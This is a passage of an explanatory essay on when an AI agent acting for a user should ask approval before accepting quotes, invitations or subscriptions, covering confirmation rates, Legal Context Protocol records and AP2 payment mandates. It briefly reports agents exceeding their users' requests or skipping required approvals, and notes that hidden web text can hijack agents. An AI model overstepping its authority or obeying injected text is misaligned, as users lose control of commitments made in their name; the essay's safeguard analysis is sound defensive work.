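Developers can set a fixed rule that makes the program running the model stop before certain actions, such as sending an email or pressing a payment button, and wait for the user. This works reliably for those actions, but a rule about emails treats a $2,400 acceptance and a thank-you note alike. Developers can also train the model to judge which steps are important enough to ask about. This is more flexible, but a model that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge what is at stake.

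OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browsing agent from January 2025 that it has since withdrawn, reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that took 50 steps needing approval would fail to ask about four times. The figure doesn't account for needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

*Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, gives a more recent figure for a feature of the company's coding agent. A second model checks the agent's actions before they run. In a small test on real cases where the agent had gone beyond its user's request, the checker let 17% of the actions through. Liu's negotiations, in which agents also sometimes skipped a required approval, are closer to Nadia's situation. The three tests measured different things, so they don't show whether agents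 are improving, but a user shouldn't assume that an agent will always stop.

### Approving without reading

A pause helps only if the user pays attention. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work, which Nadia can't do while she is in a meeting.

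People are even less likely to read contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. Nadia would therefore learn little from the prompt "Accept the terms?" She would learn more from "This renews at $39 a month until you cancel, and you give up the right to sue in court. Subscribe?" Goodwin's lawyers similarly recommend that platforms analyze a seller's terms and alert users to unfavorable ones before the purchase.

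Nadia may be worse off if she approves a prompt without reading it than if she never gets one. If the agent clicked "I agree" without asking her, she can argue that she never saw the arbitration clause, but she loses most of that argument if she tapped "Allow" under a sentence describing the clause.

### Limits that the counterpart can see

If the agent writes from a separate address, as Iris does, its apparent authority depends on what Nadia did to vouch for it. She can limit that authority by writing to the decorator once from her own address: "Iris can arrange times, but only I agree to prices." After that, he can't reasonably believe that Iris may accept his quote, and he knows to contact Nadia about money. Nadia should name the kind of decision she has reserved but not the amount, because he would infer from "Iris can't go above $2,000" that she is probably willing to pay $2,000.

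Calendar programs already offer a reply to invitations between yes and no, usually labeled "Maybe" or "Tentative". Nadia doesn't promise to come by sending it, so she can still decline on any of the philosophers' accounts. But if the reply has no end date, the host has to plan for eight people without knowing whether there will be eight. And if Nadia's agent sends a tentative reply to every invitation, her friends will learn to ignore them.

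Similarly, a provisional reply to the decorator's quote, like "Let me check and get back to you", doesn't accept his offer, so neither side is bound and he may give Monday to somebody else. Nadia can't keep the slot without committing to it unless he agrees to hold it, perhaps for a deposit.

The wording has to show clearly that confirmation is still needed. "Provisionally yes" could mean that Nadia is bound unless she objects, and the bank in *Stonehill* lost because its "subject to" was too ambiguous. Conduct has to match the wording too. If the agent writes "provisional" but then sends the decorator the door code for Monday, he has some reason to think the deal is done.

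The agent could tell the decorator, "I'm Nadia's AI agent and can't accept quotes, so there is no booking unless she confirms $2,400 and Monday herself by six tonight." For the dinner, it could write, "Saturday looks free, but Nadia hasn't seen your invitation, so please don't count her in unless she says yes by Thursday noon." With either message, the answer is no if Nadia forgets to reply. She may lose the decorator or miss the dinner, but nobody will buy paint or fish because they think she has agreed.

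### The Legal Context Protocol

If a user lets an agent complete a deal, she may later have to prove what it agreed to. On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for records of such deals. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the standard makes a deal's terms easy to find beforehand and provable afterwards. Its only firm requirement, according to the protocol's *The Standard*, is that a service publish a small file at a fixed web address showing where its terms are.

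Everything else is optional and comes in levels. Suppose the $39 service has adopted the third of the four, which adds a signed acceptance. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* and the worked example in its *Appendix A*, where the buyer is a company, describe how the purchase would go.

1. The service publishes its terms with a hash, a code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character.
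2. Nadia's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and checks that the two match.
3. A separate program compares the terms with rules that Nadia has set, for instance about which country's law may apply. The company in the example lets its agent sign alone only below $10,000, so a $25,000 commitment goes to an employee, who reads the terms and approves.
4. The agent signs the hash, the details of the deal and the time with a digital key.
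5. The service checks the signature and returns a receipt with the same hash. Both sides keep copies.

If Nadia and the service later disagree about whether the terms included the arbitration clause that day, either can recompute a saved copy's hash to settle which text applied. The signature would show that someone or something with access to the key accepted the text at a certain time.

*Level 3* goes further and treats the signature as proof that a particular party consented, which the signer can't deny. That is too strong when the agent holds the key, because Nadia may never have heard of the deal and UETA defines an electronic signature by a person's intent to sign. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* is more careful. It says that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase under published terms alone binds its user, and it warns the other side not to assume that a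 signature resolves every question of authority.

The rules that Nadia set in step 3 may help her more than the signature does. *Appendix E* treats them as a record of actual authority. On DeMott's view, as Mik describes it, software can't hold authority in the legal sense, but the rules would still show what Nadia wanted. If she had ruled out arbitration and the agent signed anyway, they would be good evidence against the company that built the agent. They would be weaker evidence against the service, which never saw them. If her rules allowed arbitration, the service could use them against her.

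At *Level 1*, the lowest level of the Legal Context Protocol, there is no signature, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent to the terms. Courts aren't bound by the standard, and US courts often refuse to enforce terms against consumers on the basis of a purchase alone.

PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a deal. Both descriptions can be correct if the halt comes from the buyer's own rules in step 3. The standard recommends human review above a threshold but leaves it to the buyer to set one.

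### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can stop a purchase that exceeds the user's limit. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. Google has released a version that covers purchases made while the user is away, and has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the handover to April 28, 2026.

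With AP2, Nadia's hotel booking would follow the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists what it may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate contains the $500 limit and the permitted card.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows Nadia both drafts. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and her key signs them. The mandates name the agent's own key, so another program can't use them.
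3. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a record of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which apply the open ones to that order.
5. The company that holds Nadia's card details compares the payment mandate with her limit. Because $900 is more than $500, it refuses to release them.
6. If the room had cost $480, the hotel would have checked the checkout mandate, its payment processor would have checked the payment, and each would have returned a signed receipt.

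Ordinary code makes these checks, so they are more dependable than an instruction to the model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden text on a web page from hijacking an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The agent also doesn't need to tell the hotel about the $500 limit, because the payment mandate goes to the companies that process the payment. If the hotel isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require Nadia to come back and approve the final order herself.

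In a dispute, the records would show which limits Nadia approved, what the hotel offered and whether the two matched. But the agent drafts those limits, so if it entered $5,000 by mistake and Nadia approved without reading, her signature would be evidence against her. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user with her consent. The record then shows only that the provider vouched for her approval, which is weak evidence in a dispute between her and that provider.

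AP2's standard limits cover sellers, items, amounts, dates and repeat payments, but not legal terms. In an earlier version, a sample mandate in AP2's *A2A extension* had a field that required the purchase to be refundable. The current list has no such limit, but developers can add their own. Without one, a non-refundable room for $480 would pass every check. A mandate for one payment of $39 would stop the agent from paying again, but it wouldn't remove the renewal clause from Nadia's contract.

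AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how to use them to resolve a dispute. The research firm Four Pillars describes how AP2 can work with another standard, the Legal Context Protocol. In its scenario, a buyer's agent carries an AP2 mandate and saves the seller's terms under the Legal Context Protocol. The mandate shows whether the agent stayed within its limits, and the saved terms show which country's law applies and where to complain.

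### Will sellers use these standards?

Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol, but Four Pillars points out that nothing forces a seller to adopt it. Sellers bear the cost of adopting it now and benefit only later, in the occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run major systems for agent purchases, were not founding contributors and could add similar records to their own systems. Four Pillars discloses that it may have financial interests in the digital assets it discusses, but these criticisms don't depend on those interests.

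AP2 may also change, because the FIDO Alliance plans to review and develop it further. Neither standard would be much use to Nadia's decorator, who quotes by email and has no checkout page, or to her dinner host.

### Which acts need approval?

Lawyers at Goodwin think that requiring users to review the terms before every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. The same is true of requiring them to approve messages. If Nadia takes 30 seconds to approve each of 40 short replies a day, she spends 20 minutes on them, perhaps as long as she would have needed to write them.

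An agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong yes is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose the agent is wrong one time in twenty, and asking takes 30 seconds of Nadia's time, worth 25 cents. If moving a routine meeting back costs everyone involved a total of $2, the expected loss is 10 cents, so the agent should go ahead. Backing out of the decorator's job could cost $1,600, so the expected loss is $80, and the agent should ask. The calculation has to include the other side's losses. Otherwise, an agent could accept every dinner invitation without asking, because the host pays for the food.

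Nobody can calculate this for every email, but users can sort actions in advance by how easy they are to reverse, how much harm a mistake would do and how much someone else will rely on the answer.

| Nadia's act | Can she reverse it? | Cost of a mistake | Who relies on it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Easily, until the host shops | About $40 of food | The host | Reply provisionally |
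| Decorator | Only with his agreement or by paying damages | Up to $1,600 | The decorator, who may refuse other work | Reply provisionally and ask Nadia |
| Subscription | She can stop the payments, but perhaps not escape the arbitration clause | $39 a month | Hardly anyone | Ask Nadia if the terms include renewal or arbitration |

Some acts need no approval under this test. The agent can ask five decorators for quotes or mark Saturday as "maybe" in Nadia's own calendar. It can also reserve a restaurant table with free cancellation, as long as it cancels in time if she decides not to go.

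How the agent should answer the dinner invitation depends on how soon the dinner is. If it is three weeks away and the host is a close friend whose invitations Nadia always accepts, the agent could accept, because she would have plenty of time to correct a mistake. If the dinner is the next day, even a provisional reply is of little use to a host who is about to go shopping, so the agent should try to reach Nadia at once.

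A short delay may be enough with the decorator. He wrote in the evening about a job that starts on Monday, so he probably doesn't need an answer within seconds. The agent could show Nadia his quote and its proposed reply after her meeting. If he says he must know within the hour, it can send the provisional sentence and let him decide whether to wait.

A spending limit is a poor way to decide when the agent should ask Nadia. The $39 subscription would pass almost any limit she might set, and a refund would cover most of what she could lose in the first month. But she could lose much more if, for instance, the service leaked her card details, and an arbitration clause could determine where she has to take that complaint. The agent should therefore decide whether to ask based on the term that is hardest to undo. Nadia could tell it once that she accepts monthly plans she can cancel online,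 but wants to see any contract that takes away her right to go to court.
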